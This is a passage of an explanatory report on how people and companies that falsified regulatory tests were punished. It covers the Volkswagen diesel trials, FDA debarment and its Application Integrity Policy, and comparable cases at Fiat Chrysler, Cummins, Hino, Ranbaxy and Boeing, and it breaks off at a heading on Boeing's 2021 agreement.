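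Two more trials began in November 2025 and April 2026. The fourth was due to open on 2 November 2026, but one of the three defendants stayed away on health grounds, which the presiding judge did not accept as a sufficient excuse. At the next hearing the defendant, who is 66, said that sitting or lying down was too painful and walked around the courtroom while prosecutors read the charges. The police arrested the defendant afterwards so that the trial could continue, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Haftbefehl gegen Angeklagten im VW-Dieselprozess erlassen*. A court lifted the arrest warrant the same month, according to the news agency report *Haftbefehl gegen Ex-VW-Manager aufgehoben* (2026).

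Eleven people were originally accused in the fourth case. Prosecutors dropped it against eight of them in return for payments. German law allows this for less serious offences if the court and the accused agree, and the accused are not convicted or found guilty. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal* cites a report that a former head of Volkswagen's American subsidiary avoided a public trial in this way by paying €48,500. Schmidt, who ran one office in the United States, paid a fine roughly seven times as large and also went to prison.

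The fifth and last large trial opened on 24 November 2026 against six former managers and employees. The court had conditionally dropped the case against a seventh shortly before. Prosecutors accuse the six of, among other things, knowing about the illegal software and failing to stop Volkswagen from making and selling more than nine million cars with it. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* reports that the judges have set more than 150 hearing dates, running to December 2028. Four of these trials are now in progress in Braunschweig.

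### Where Winterkorn's case stands

Winterkorn was originally a defendant in the first Braunschweig trial, but the court separated his case in 2021 because of his health. His own trial opened in September 2024 and stopped after a few days of hearings when he had an accident. The court has since provisionally discontinued it because he is unfit to stand trial. During the trial, he denied all criminal responsibility.

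The court has halted Winterkorn's trial only provisionally, so it has neither acquitted him nor dropped the charges. It could resume the trial if he recovered, but he is now 79 and nobody has announced a date. The American charges do not depend on the German ones, but they cannot lead to a trial while he stays in Germany. A verdict against Winterkorn, the highest-ranking defendant, now looks unlikely in either country.

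### Eleven years and two prison terms

The EPA made the fraud public in September 2015. The American court sentenced Liang 23 months later and Schmidt about 27 months after the disclosure. Both had pleaded guilty, so neither had a long trial. In Germany, a court sentenced Stadler seven years and nine months after the disclosure, and the first Braunschweig verdict came after nine years and eight months.

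The delay in Braunschweig is still growing. By December 2026 the first verdict had been under appeal for a year and a half. If the last trial uses all its hearing dates, its verdict will come more than 13 years after the exposure and about 22 years after engineers began designing the software. A manager who was 45 when the scheme began would be 67 by then, and might well have retired before learning the punishment. Any appeal would add to the delay.

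Several things delayed the German trials. The coronavirus pandemic postponed the first trial more than once. Defendants fell ill, and the court had to examine decisions that many people had made over nearly a decade. Prosecutors also brought their cases in successive groups, so the last defendants waited more than five years longer for a trial than the first ones. American prosecutors avoided most of these delays because the two defendants they could reach admitted guilt. It is hard to know how long a contested American trial of Winterkorn would have taken.

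In the United States, 2 of 13 defendants (15%) went to prison. A conservative count for the United States and Germany together is 29 defendants, of whom 2 (7%) have served a prison sentence. This count includes Liang and Schmidt, the four defendants in Munich, and the 23 people originally accused in the first, fourth and fifth Braunschweig cases. The true share is probably lower, because the count leaves out the second and third Braunschweig trials and several people charged in the United States who may never have faced a German court. If Hadler and Jelden lose their appeals, the share of this group will double to 14%.

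These figures do not include time in custody before trial, which courts impose because they fear that a suspect will flee or tamper with evidence, not as punishment. Stadler's four months in custody were still a hardship, and an arrest may frighten some managers more than a distant verdict.

### Following orders

Middle managers tended to argue that others had made the decisions. Before sentencing, Schmidt wrote to the judge that he felt misused by the company. This had some basis, since the U.S. Department of Justice accepted that he had met the regulators on management's instructions. But the department's trial attorney, Benjamin Singer, told the court that Schmidt was "part of the decision making process" and had chosen to lie each time he could have told the truth.

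An order from a superior is no defence to fraud in either country if the employee knows that the conduct is illegal. It can reduce the sentence, because a court may consider a subordinate less blameworthy than the person who gave the order, but the judge still gave Schmidt the maximum. The colleague who ignored the approved script and told Californian officials the truth also weakened the argument by showing that employees could refuse.

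The four managers convicted in Braunschweig consider themselves scapegoats, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung. They also blamed one another during the proceedings. One manager accused other defendants of making untrue statements, and an engineer denied having the main responsibility. Their claim to be scapegoats is partly plausible because Volkswagen admitted that supervisors approved the software and the later false explanations, and most of those supervisors have not gone to prison. The claim is less convincing for Hadler, who ran engine development for all of Volkswagen from 2007 to 2011 and could give orders himself.

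### Not knowing

Senior managers had a better defence because they could say that nobody had told them about the cheating. American prosecutors alleged that subordinates told Winterkorn about it in May 2014 and again in July 2015, and that he agreed to continue deceiving the regulators. It is difficult to prove what a manager knew. Volkswagen said in 2016 that staff had put a memo about the American road tests in Winterkorn's weekend mail in May 2014, but that no document showed whether he had read it.

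Even a manager who read such a memo might not have realized that it described fraud. Some devices that change a car's emission controls are legal, such as those that protect the engine, and engineers can describe an illegal one as a technical irregularity. A prosecutor has to prove that the manager understood the difference. At a meeting in July 2015, employees discussed the American problem in Winterkorn's presence, but Volkswagen left open in its account whether everyone there understood that the software broke the law.

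It is easier to prove what an engineer knew than what a senior manager knew. Whoever wrote the code that recognised the test almost certainly knew it was deliberate, and a specification or an e-mail about the software may be enough to prove it. Proving what senior managers knew usually depends on conversations, which leave no record unless someone takes notes. The deletion of documents at Volkswagen made this harder.

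Prosecutors therefore need witnesses, and the people who briefed senior managers are often suspects themselves. They may refuse to testify to avoid incriminating themselves, or they may shift the blame upwards to reduce their own sentences, so judges are cautious about believing them. The Braunschweig prosecutors say they now have 34 proceedings over suspected false testimony in the earlier trials, including one against a defendant in the fourth trial. Some of those witnesses may have told the truth, but with so much testimony under suspicion, the judges can rely little on oral evidence.

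German prosecutors could make their case easier to prove in two ways. They could charge a manager with failing to stop the fraud, which did not require proof that the manager had ordered it. They could also rely on a weaker form of intent, in which a person regards a harmful result as possible and accepts it. Stadler confessed to this form of intent, admitting that he had recognised the cars might be rigged and had accepted the risk to buyers. He did not admit having known for certain that they were rigged. Similarly, deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge under American law.

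Neither method has yet led to the conviction of a member of Volkswagen's group management board for the deception before September 2015. Stadler sat on that board, but he was convicted for sales made after the deception was exposed. The board members may not have known about the deception, or they may have known and left too little evidence to convict them. The unfinished case against Winterkorn was the best opportunity to find out which explanation is true.

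### What the managers owed the company

Volkswagen could demand money from its former executives without proving that they had taken part in a fraud. Under German company law, directors who breach their duties, even through carelessness, must compensate the company. Once the company has shown a loss and conduct that might have breached a duty, the directors have to prove that they acted properly, whereas defendants in a criminal trial get the benefit of the doubt.

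In 2021 Volkswagen accused Winterkorn of failing to investigate the American problem promptly and fully after July 2015, and settled. Winterkorn agreed to pay €11.2 million, Stadler €4.1 million, Hatz €1.5 million and Knirsch €1 million. The directors' liability insurers agreed to pay about €270 million. The four men's share was about 6% of the €288 million total, which was less than 1% of what the scandal had cost Volkswagen. Winterkorn's payment was smaller than his 2014 salary and bonus of almost €16 million.

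Insurance of this kind generally excludes deliberate wrongdoing, so both Volkswagen and the executives benefited from settlements that did not require the executives to admit they had known about the cheating. Volkswagen received far more from the insurers than it could have collected from individuals, and the insurers covered most of the executives' very large liability. Volkswagen had already paid the €9 million that ended the market-manipulation case against Diess and Pötsch, in which prosecutors alleged that the two had told investors about the scandal too late.

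A German company can give up claims against its directors only if its shareholders agree. A majority of Volkswagen's shareholders approved the settlement with Stadler in 2021, but some challenged the vote. Tageblatt's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef* (2026) reports that Stadler was to pay €4.1 million, or 1.4%, of about €300 million in damage. In October 2026 the higher regional court in Celle declared the approval ineffective, according to Schebitz's *OLG Celle kippt VW-Haftungsvergleich mit Stadler* (2026).

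Without a valid approval, Volkswagen still has its claim. Unless a higher court reverses the ruling, the company can ask its shareholders to vote again, negotiate a larger payment or sue Stadler for the damage. A lawsuit would probably not recover most of the €300 million from Stadler personally, because few managers have that much money.

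## How does drug regulation punish people who submit false data?

In the United States, a person convicted of falsifying drug data faces prison and fines, as Volkswagen's managers did. The convicted person usually also loses the right to work for any drug company, often for life. Congress introduced this ban, a form of debarment, in 1992 after a scandal in the generic-drug industry. The FDA has since debarred about 200 people but apparently never a company. Without a conviction, the agency can still disqualify doctors from running drug trials and stop reviewing a company's applications.

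### The generic-drug scandal

A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name drug with the same active ingredient. Its maker submits an abbreviated application, which relies on the evidence that the original is safe and effective. The maker mainly has to show that the copy is bioequivalent, meaning the body absorbs it the same way. Approval therefore depends on a few tests that the company runs or commissions itself.

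In 1988 a House subcommittee began investigating how the FDA approved generic drugs, and it found that some companies were paying the agency's reviewers. The FDA's *Ashok Patel; Denial of Hearing and Final Debarment Order* (1994) describes how Patel, a senior vice-president of the generic-drug maker Par, gave about $4,500 to the head of an FDA branch that reviewed Par's applications. The judge who sentenced Patel saw no evidence that Par had received a favour in return. He compared the money to insurance, because a friendly official would not hide the company's applications.

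Other companies falsified the tests. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *FDA's Faulty Safeguards Against Corruption* (2008), written by the committee's Republican staff, describes how Bolar, a Long Island company, substituted the brand-name product for its own when it sought approval for its generics. The tests therefore compared the brand-name product with itself, and Bolar was almost certain to pass. Bolar also kept a second, fraudulent set of production documents to show to inspectors. In 1991 it pleaded guilty to 20 charges, and the court ordered it to pay $10 million and withdraw its approved applications.

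The FDA reinspected factories and fired the employees who had taken bribes, but it could not check everything. David Read, who chaired the agency's debarment task force, told the FDA's consumer magazine in 1997 that drug approval rests on "a system of trust", because the agency receives hundreds of applications a year, each many volumes long. Congress therefore tried to remove dishonest people from the industry. By the time it acted, prosecutors had obtained 26 convictions and guilty pleas. The House passed the *Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992* by 413 votes to 0, and the Act took effect that May.

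### Which convictions lead to a ban?

The Act divides debarment into mandatory cases, in which the FDA has no choice, and permissive ones, in which it decides for itself.

| | Mandatory debarment | Permissive debarment |
|---|---|---|
| People: grounds | Federal felony relating to the development, approval or regulation of any drug | Federal misdemeanour or state felony of the same kind; conspiracy; some other felonies, such as fraud or perjury; in some cases, another person's conviction |
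| People: length | Life | Up to 5 years per offence |
| Companies: grounds | Federal felony relating to the development or approval of a generic drug, with a conviction after 13 May 1992 | Earlier or lesser offences relating to generic applications; conspiracy |
| Companies: length | 1 to 10 years, or permanent for a repeat within 10 years | Up to 5 years per offence |

The FDA can impose permissive debarment terms back to back, so some debarments last 20 or 25 years. It has to start proceedings within five years of the conviction. A guilty plea counts as a conviction once a court accepts it, and a conviction counts even if an appeal is pending.

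Under one permissive ground, the FDA can debar a senior manager whom no court has convicted. It must first have debarred someone else for a crime committed while the manager worked for the same company. It must then find that the manager knew about the conduct or deliberately avoided finding out, knew that it was illegal, and failed to report it or take other adequate action within a reasonable time. This rule targets the kind of executive whom prosecutors struggled to convict in the Volkswagen case. Knowledge is still hard to prove, and the manager can ask a federal court to decide the case anew. By 2008 the FDA had ordered only nine permissive debarments of any kind.

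### What the ban covers

A debarred person may not provide services "in any capacity" to a company that has an approved drug or a pending application. A federal appeals court read these words literally, saying that even a job as a cook in a drug company's cafeteria would be illegal because the cook could be in close contact with management. The ban also covers some jobs with contractors that serve drug companies. The FDA refuses to review generic applications that a debarred person helped to prepare.

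None of this legally counts as punishment. Patel had been sentenced in 1989, three years before the Act, and argued that the Constitution forbids both retroactive punishment and a second punishment for the same crime. He added that a lifetime ban would leave him no chance to show that he was no longer a threat. The FDA replied that debarment protects the public and does not punish the offender. It cited an 1898 decision in which the Supreme Court let New York bar a doctor from practice over an earlier felony.

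Courts have accepted this reasoning, which allowed the FDA to debar the people whose crimes had led to the Act. They made up 32 of the first 71 people on its debarment list. The distinction between protection and punishment may not mean much, however, to a chemist who has trained for years to work in the drug industry.

### How a lifetime ban can end early

The FDA can reduce a lifetime ban to as little as one year if the banned person applies after giving "substantial assistance" to investigators or prosecutors in a drug-related case. The FDA also expects persuasive evidence of rehabilitation.

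This gives offenders a reason to testify against their superiors, which few witnesses in the Braunschweig trials seem to have had. The incentive is weak if the FDA rarely grants the reduction, which seems to be the case. The agency's lists of current and expired debarments contain 152 lifetime bans, of which eight (5%) ended through this procedure. One of those eight bans lasted a year and another 28 years. The FDA withdrew two more under a rule for people whose convictions a court has reversed. The lists do not record how many people applied, and many of the others may have had nothing to offer prosecutors.

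### Civil penalties

The Act also sets civil penalties for making false statements in generic-drug applications, for bribery and obstruction, and for knowingly withholding a material fact, such as a failed test, that the person had a duty to disclose.

These penalties are easier to impose than a criminal sentence because the Act defines "knowingly" to include reckless disregard for the truth. A manager who signs a report without caring whether its figures are right could owe up to $250,000, even without knowing that any were false. The FDA may pay an informant up to half of the penalty, capped at $250,000. The agency must also withdraw approval of a generic drug if the company obtained that approval through bribery, fraud or a material false statement.

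### How the certification recruits other companies

Every drug application, brand-name or generic, must include a signed statement that the applicant did not and will not use a debarred person's services in connection with the application. Applicants for generics must also list relevant convictions from the previous five years, their own and those of affiliated people responsible for the application.

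A company has good reason not to hire a debarred chemist for its research department. If it hires the chemist, it must either leave the legally required certification out of its application or make a false statement to the government by signing it, which can be a crime. Either way, the company owes up to $1 million for knowingly employing the chemist, and the chemist owes up to $250,000 for taking the job.

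Employers can easily check whether an applicant is debarred because the FDA publishes the names. An employer that never checks may be reckless, and the Act treats recklessness as knowledge. The FDA's list includes notes distinguishing three debarred people from researchers with similar names, which suggests that employers do check. The ban therefore costs the FDA little to enforce, because thousands of employers screen applicants on its behalf.

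Debarment is much weaker when the employer helps the debarred person evade it. In 1996 the FDA debarred John Copanos, a drug-company owner, for life after he pleaded guilty to distributing misbranded drugs. The following year the president of another firm, Consolidated Pharmaceutical Group, swore in court documents that Copanos was no longer associated with it. About two years later an FDA field office learned that this was false, and investigators established that Copanos was still helping to run the company. In 2001 a court convicted the president of making false statements, and in 2003 Copanos was convicted of conspiracy. The discovery depended on information reaching the field office, and the congressional staff questioned whether the FDA monitored debarred people at all.

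### From a false record to a lifetime ban

The case of Satish Shah, the research supervisor at Par, shows how the parts of the system work together. Par wanted to sell a generic tablet combining triamterene and hydrochlorothiazide. Before applying to the FDA, a company makes a small pilot batch of tablets and tests them for bioequivalence and stability. The FDA uses the batch records to learn what the tested tablets contained and how the company made them. If the records are false, a good test result may not apply to the tablets that patients will take.

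Shah submitted false records for this batch, and on 30 April 1993 a court sentenced him on several counts, including one under section 1001.

The FDA began its own proceedings with a certified letter, which Shah received that October. The letter offered him a hearing only if he could identify specific facts in dispute. The conviction had settled everything except whether the crime related to the development, approval or regulation of a drug, and false records in a drug application did. Shah asked for a hearing in November but sent nothing to support the request.

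The agency denied the hearing and barred Shah for life from 1 August 1994, 15 months after he was sentenced. The order lists his address as a federal prison in Pennsylvania. He was still on the list in February 2026, more than 31 years after the ban began.

### How many people has the FDA debarred?

The FDA had debarred 38 people by 1997 and 71 by February 2008. Lachman Consultants (2025), a firm that advises drug companies, put the number of debarments related to drug applications at 150 in November 2025. That figure matches the length of the FDA's current list, which leaves out most people whose bans have ended. The current and expired lists together included 209 people by February 2026, after removing two duplicates.

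The FDA debarred about 2.5 people a year in the five years before February 2008, and nearly eight a year in the 18 years after that. The current list includes 11 people debarred in 2024 and two in 2025.

The lists do not give offences, so counting exactly how many of the 209 people falsified data would require reading about 200 separate orders. Some were debarred for other offences, such as the Kansas City pharmacist who diluted cancer drugs. Lachman Consultants says that most of the original debarments concerned falsified data or false information given to the FDA. Published accounts of individual cases identify at least 11 debarred people who falsified trial data, production records or blood records, but the true number is probably several times higher.

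Recent cases often involve small research clinics that drug companies pay to run trials. The Justice Department's *Clinical Researchers Sentenced in Connection with Scheme to Falsify Drug Trial Data* describes two employees of the Tellus clinic who fabricated medical records for people who were not in its trials. A court ordered the defendants to pay $2.1 million in restitution, and the FDA debarred both employees for life in March 2022. *Florida doctor, staff members convicted of falsifying clinical trials* (Weaver, 2026) reported in November 2026 that a doctor and several employees of a research centre had been convicted. If these are federal felony convictions, the FDA will have to debar them for life too.

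### Why is no company on the list?

The FDA has apparently never debarred a company. The sections for firms in its current and expired debarment lists are both empty, and the congressional staff found no corporate debarments in the Act's first 15 years.

This is partly because the Act covers few corporate crimes. Congress wrote the company provisions for the generic industry, and a company can be debarred only for crimes related to the development or approval of a generic drug. A brand-name company that falsifies a new drug application therefore cannot be debarred, although its employees can. Makers of medical devices are exempt altogether. In 1996 Flavine, a bulk drug broker, pleaded guilty in a case about counterfeit antibiotics. The FDA later explained that it did not normally debar for crimes unrelated to product applications, and that the criminal penalties were a "significant deterrent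 to wrongdoing".

The charge also affects whether a company is debarred. The Act requires debarment for a company convicted of a felony for falsifying a generic application, but makes it optional for conspiracy to commit the same felony. Copley, a generic-drug maker in Massachusetts, changed how it produced four drugs without telling the FDA and falsified records to hide the changes. It pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy in 1997 and paid $10.65 million, then the largest fine imposed on a drug company. The FDA did not propose to debar it. The Defense Logistics Agency proposed barring Copley from government contracts, but settled for an agreement on the accuracy of its records.

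The FDA could have debarred both Copley and Bolar. It barred Bolar's chief executive for life in 1993, but it has not published a general explanation for sparing companies. One plausible reason is that a corporate ban also harms people who did nothing wrong, including employees and patients who would benefit from cheaper generics. Another is that the FDA could stop a company's applications by other means that did not require a conviction.

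### Delay and disuse

Congressional staff reviewed 21 debarments since 2000 and found that the FDA took an average of 38 months after a conviction just to send the first notice. They also listed 40 people from three years of FDA enforcement reports who had been convicted of crimes and whom they thought the agency could and should have debarred.

The worst cases support the criticism that the FDA is slow to debar offenders. Anne Kirkman-Campbell, a doctor in Gadsden, Alabama, enrolled more than 400 patients in a safety trial of the antibiotic Ketek, and some of those recorded as taking the drug said they had never received it. She pleaded guilty to fraud in October 2003 and went to prison, but the FDA debarred her only in September 2008. In another case, the agency waited almost five years, sent the notice to the wrong address, and had to drop the case because it missed the legal deadline.

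Some of the staff's other evidence is weaker. The FDA's 38 months cannot be compared with the Federal Communications Commission's average of eight months, as the staff did, because the FDA figure runs from conviction to first notice and the commission's runs from notice to debarment. The list of 40 also includes Copanos, whom the FDA had already barred for life.

*Oversight of Clinical Investigators* (2009), a review by Congress's auditors at the GAO, examined all 18 debarment proceedings against people who ran or coordinated clinical trials. More than half had taken at least four years from conviction, and the longest had taken nearly 11. The FDA had set no deadlines for the steps in the process, and the staff responsible had competing duties. The law allowed convicted people to keep working during the delay, though nobody could be sure how many did.

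The FDA responded by setting deadlines, and Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA strengthens disqualify & debar actions* (2009) reported that the agency had also added staff and centralised the work. The FDA later debarred at least five of the people whom the congressional staff had said it missed. One was Bruce Diamond, a pharmacologist in Georgia, who had pleaded guilty in 1997. His ban began in November 2013, nearly 16 years later.

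After the FDA promised reform, The Pink Sheet's *Clinical Researcher Debarments Proceeding Slowly, Despite FDA Promises Of Reform* found that debarring a convicted doctor still took years. A recent case went faster. A jury convicted Miguel Montalvo and Ivette Portela in September 2023 over fabricated trial data, according to the FDA's *Miami Medical Clinic Owner and Pharmacist Convicted in Clinical Trial Fraud Scheme* (2023). The Justice Department's *Florida Medical Clinic Owner and Pharmacy Technician Sentenced to Prison* gives their sentences as 71 and 46 months. The FDA debarred both in November 2024, about 14 months after the verdict. A delay of that length does little harm when offenders are in prison, as these two would still have been.

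### Disqualifying investigators without a conviction

Debarment usually requires a criminal conviction. The FDA can act sooner, without a prosecution, against a clinical investigator, the doctor or scientist responsible for a drug trial at a particular site. Its regulations allow it to disqualify an investigator who repeatedly or deliberately broke its rules or submitted false information to the agency or to the company paying for the trial.

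The FDA begins disqualification with a letter that sets out the allegations and invites the investigator to explain. Investigators can contest the allegations in further steps, and the FDA's commissioner makes the final decision. Many agree to disqualification instead. Disqualified investigators may not receive experimental drugs, so they cannot run trials. They can regain the right if they convince the commissioner that they will follow the rules.

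The case of Richard Borison, a psychiatrist who worked with Diamond, shows why the power to disqualify investigators is useful. Borison pleaded guilty to 36 counts, including false statements, in October 1998, and accepted disqualification a month later. The FDA did not debar him until September 2003, almost five years later. The congressional staff said he could still have taken part in trials during that time, but they also reported his disqualification, which prevented him from running one.

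Disqualification is a narrower sanction than debarment. It stops a person from acting as an investigator but not from taking another job at a drug company, and it does not apply to study coordinators, who often fill in the records. In 2009, an investigator disqualified over a drug trial could also still run trials of medical devices. The GAO criticised this gap, and the FDA agreed to close it.

The process can also be slow. The GAO reviewed 52 proceedings begun between 1998 and 2008. The shortest took 26 days, the longest took more than a decade, and about a third took over two years. Proceedings generally lasted longer the more the investigator contested them, so a dishonest investigator could delay the outcome by fighting it.

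A larger weakness is that the FDA has to discover the misconduct first. It inspected less than 1% of 350,000 trial sites between fiscal years 2000 and 2005, according to Health Imaging's *Scrutinized FDA bars larger number of clinical trial investigators*. Investigators who invented patients in those years therefore had little reason to expect an inspection.

### Stopping a company's applications

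For companies, the FDA's main tool is the Application Integrity Policy, adopted in September 1991, eight months before Congress passed the Act. The FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991) describes two aims: to establish whether suspect data were valid, and to remove products the agency had approved on fraudulent data.

The FDA's Application Integrity Policy applies when a company commits what the FDA calls a wrongful act, such as submitting a fraudulent application, making an untrue statement of a material fact or offering a bribe. The agency then tells the company, in a letter based on the model in its *AIP Procedures*, that reviewers will put aside its pending applications and any new ones. The FDA can make an exception when a review would clearly serve public health, for example if patients need a drug that nobody else makes.

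The freeze lasts while the FDA assesses whether the company's data are valid. The agency works out how far the misconduct extended, inspects the company and reviews an audit the company must provide. It may examine applications beyond those directly affected. Reviews resume once the company has corrected the problems and the FDA trusts its data again.

Under the FDA's Application Integrity Policy, the company has to show that its data are sound, whereas in a prosecution the government has to prove that the company lied. Delay helps a company that is being prosecuted, but under the policy it postpones the income from new products. The policy also covers brand-name drugs and medical devices, which corporate debarment does not. One objection is that the FDA can cause this loss of income before any court has examined the evidence. In the agency's defence, it is only declining to rely on data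 that it has reason to doubt.

The freeze can last as long as the longest temporary debarment. The FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* gives start and end dates for four companies, which spent between 18 months and ten years under the policy. The congressional staff criticised the FDA for not acting against Biochimica Opos, an Italian manufacturer that had pleaded guilty to conspiracy over false reports, but the list shows that the company was under the policy until March 2005.

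The FDA now seems to use the policy very little. In August 2026 the list contained 11 companies, including the Indian manufacturer Ranbaxy, and five of them had gone out of business. The agency had not added a company since October 2011. But falsification has continued. In June 2026 the agency warned drug companies about outside testing laboratories that were falsifying data, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. A company that relies on such a laboratory may not know that its application is false, which makes the FDA's reluctance to freeze all the company's products easier to understand.

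## Were other companies that falsified tests punished in the same way?

For the most part, they were not. The generic-drug maker Ranbaxy, Fiat Chrysler's American subsidiary and the Japanese truck maker Hino pleaded guilty, as Volkswagen did. The engine maker Cummins paid a larger civil penalty than Volkswagen but faced no criminal charge, and Boeing admitted to a crime but has not been convicted. Prosecutors appear to have charged only four people in these five cases. One pleaded guilty and was sentenced to one day, and a jury acquitted another. AveXis, a gene-therapy company that gave the FDA manipulated data, paid no penalty.

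| Company | What it misreported | How it came out | Company convicted? | Main payments | Individuals charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranbaxy (2013) | Testing of drugs from two Indian factories | Whistleblower | Yes, seven felonies | $150 million criminal, $350 million civil | Apparently none |
| Fiat Chrysler (2022) | Emission controls of over 100,000 diesel vehicles | EPA testing | Yes, conspiracy | $96 million fine, $204 million forfeiture, $800 million civil settlement (2019) | Three: one sentenced to a day in prison, no published outcome for two |
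| Cummins (2024) | Engine software in nearly a million pickup trucks | EPA testing | No | $1.675 billion civil penalty, over $325 million in remedies | Apparently none |
| Hino (2025) | Altered and invented engine-test data | EPA testing | Yes, conspiracy | $522 million fine, $525 million civil penalty, $1.087 billion forfeiture that civil payments reduce | Apparently none |
| Boeing (2021–2026) | Flight-control software of the 737 MAX | Investigation after a fatal crash | No | $487 million penalty, $1.77 billion to airlines, $944.5 million to victims' families | One, acquitted |
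| AveXis (2019) | Data in a gene-therapy application | Whistleblower, then late disclosure by the company | No | None | Apparently none |

### Three makers of diesel engines

Fiat Chrysler's fraud closely resembled Volkswagen's. Its American subsidiary, FCA US, sold more than 100,000 Jeep Grand Cherokees and Ram 1500 pickups whose diesel engines emitted less NOx in the official test than on the road. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *FCA US LLC Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions*, the company called part of this "cycle beating", after the cycle of speeds that the test follows. Without cycle beating, the vehicles could not have both passed the test and earned the fuel-economy rating that FCA US wanted to advertise. The company then misled regulators about the engines' software, both in its applications and in meetings and written answers to their questions.

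In August 2022 a court in Detroit fined FCA US $96 million, ordered it to forfeit another $204 million as proceeds of the crime, and put it on probation for three years. The company had already agreed in January 2019 to an $800 million settlement of civil claims by the Justice Department and California, according to TFLcar's *FCA US Placed on Probation for Three Years* (2022).

Prosecutors also charged three diesel managers, Emanuele Palma, Sergio Pasini and Gianluca Sabbioni, with conspiracy and violations of the Clean Air Act, and accused Palma of lying to federal investigators. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. FCA* records that Palma pleaded guilty in July 2023 and was sentenced to one day in prison, with credit for time served. The department lists the case as closed but gives no outcome for Pasini or Sabbioni. Volkswagen engineer James Liang, who also pleaded guilty,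 was sentenced to 40 months in prison.

Cummins built the engines for larger Ram pickups and applied for their certificates itself. According to the EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the case, about 630,000 trucks from model years 2013 to 2019 contained software that weakened exhaust treatment in some normal driving. Another 330,000 contained software that did not raise emissions, but Cummins broke the rules by failing to disclose it.

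The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States and California Announce Diesel Engine Manufacturer Cummins Inc. Agrees to* reports that the January 2024 settlement included a civil penalty of $1.675 billion, the largest in any Clean Air Act case, and more than $325 million for repairs and pollution projects. No court decided whether anyone at Cummins had meant to cheat. The company's shares fell 2.3% when news of the deal broke in December 2023. Insurance Journal's *Truck Engine Maker Cummins to Pay Record $1.675 Billion US Environmental Fine* (2023) quoted analysts who expected no effect on its normal operations.

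From 2010 to 2019, Hino's engineers altered emissions results, ran tests improperly and made up results for tests they had never run, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hino Motors, a Toyota Subsidiary, Agrees to Plead Guilty*. They also submitted false carbon dioxide data, which made the engines' official fuel consumption wrong. Hino imported and sold more than 105,000 engines that did not meet the rules. ABC News' *Toyota's truck division Hino to pay $1.6 billion* reported that Hino acknowledged in 2022 that it had falsified emissions data as far back as 2003.

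Hino pleaded guilty to conspiracy in March 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Hino Motors Ltd* (2025) lists the sentence as a $521.76 million fine, a $1.087 billion forfeiture and five years' probation, during which Hino may not import its diesel engines into the United States. That ban closely resembles the corporate debarment that the FDA has apparently never used. The EPA also voided the certificates for Hino's 2010–2019 engines, its largest such action to date.

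The $1.6 billion that newspapers reported Hino would pay is the fine plus the forfeiture. Hino can subtract its payments under the civil settlements from the forfeiture, much as Volkswagen could count compensation towards its fine. The civil settlements were worth about $980 million, including a $525 million civil penalty based partly on Hino's finances. Most of the forfeiture may therefore be money that Hino already owed under those settlements.

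Hino's criminal fine and civil penalty come to about $10,000 per engine, compared with about $7,300 per car for Volkswagen and $2,700 per truck for Cummins. The comparison is rough because Hino's engines mostly went into heavy trucks, which cost more than cars.

The EPA caught Hino through its usual confirmatory testing and Cummins through a newer kind of test. After the Volkswagen scandal, the agency warned manufacturers that it would also test vehicles with non-standard driving patterns, which would be harder for defeat devices to detect. It first found suspicious software in Cummins's 2019 trucks and then looked at earlier ones. The EPA says the 2019 software differed from what Cummins had used before. If so, Cummins put a new defeat device on the market after Volkswagen had pleaded guilty and the EPA had announced that it was looking for such devices.

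### A drug maker and a whistleblower

The FDA does not repeat drug companies' tests, so it depends more than the EPA on people who come forward. Eban (2013) reported in *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’* that the court unsealed a whistleblower's lawsuit against Ranbaxy on the day the company pleaded guilty. The False Claims Act, which punishes fraud involving government spending, lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

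Ranbaxy's American subsidiary admitted seven felonies in May 2013. According to the International Business Times, three concerned adulterated drugs from two factories in India and four concerned false statements to the FDA. The company had lied about how it tested the drugs. It paid $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million for civil claims. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013) called this the largest drug-safety settlement with a generic manufacturer to date.

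Ranbaxy's parent company said the misconduct was several years old and that its current managers had cooperated fully, according to the law firm Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013). But the FDA still had Ranbaxy under its Application Integrity Policy 13 years after the plea.

### What Boeing hid from the aviation regulator

Boeing accurately described a piece of software to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), changed the software, and then hid the change from the officials who were relying on the description. The offence did not involve a false figure in a test report.

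The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) contains the facts Boeing admitted. Before American airlines could fly the 737 MAX, one FAA group had to decide how much extra training 737 pilots needed. Boeing wanted "Level B" training, which a pilot could finish on a tablet in a few hours. A stricter level would have required time in a full-flight simulator, making the aircraft less attractive to airlines. Koenig reported in *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA* (2022) that simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per plane.

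The software, called MCAS, automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. In 2015 Boeing told the training group that MCAS could switch on only in a sharp, high-speed turn that passenger flights would not normally make. Boeing later extended it to nearly the whole speed range, including speeds around take-off and landing. Boeing told the FAA officials who assessed the aircraft's airworthiness about the change, but not the training group.

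In November 2016 the aircraft's chief technical pilot noticed the change during a simulator session. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". According to Boeing's admissions, the two men then concealed the change, and the chief pilot twice asked the FAA to delete MCAS from its training report. The report, published in July 2017, did not mention MCAS and required only Level B training.

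A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The training group learned how widely MCAS could operate only after that crash. A second crash, in Ethiopia the following March, killed 157.

### The 2021 agreement and the acquittal of Mark Forkner

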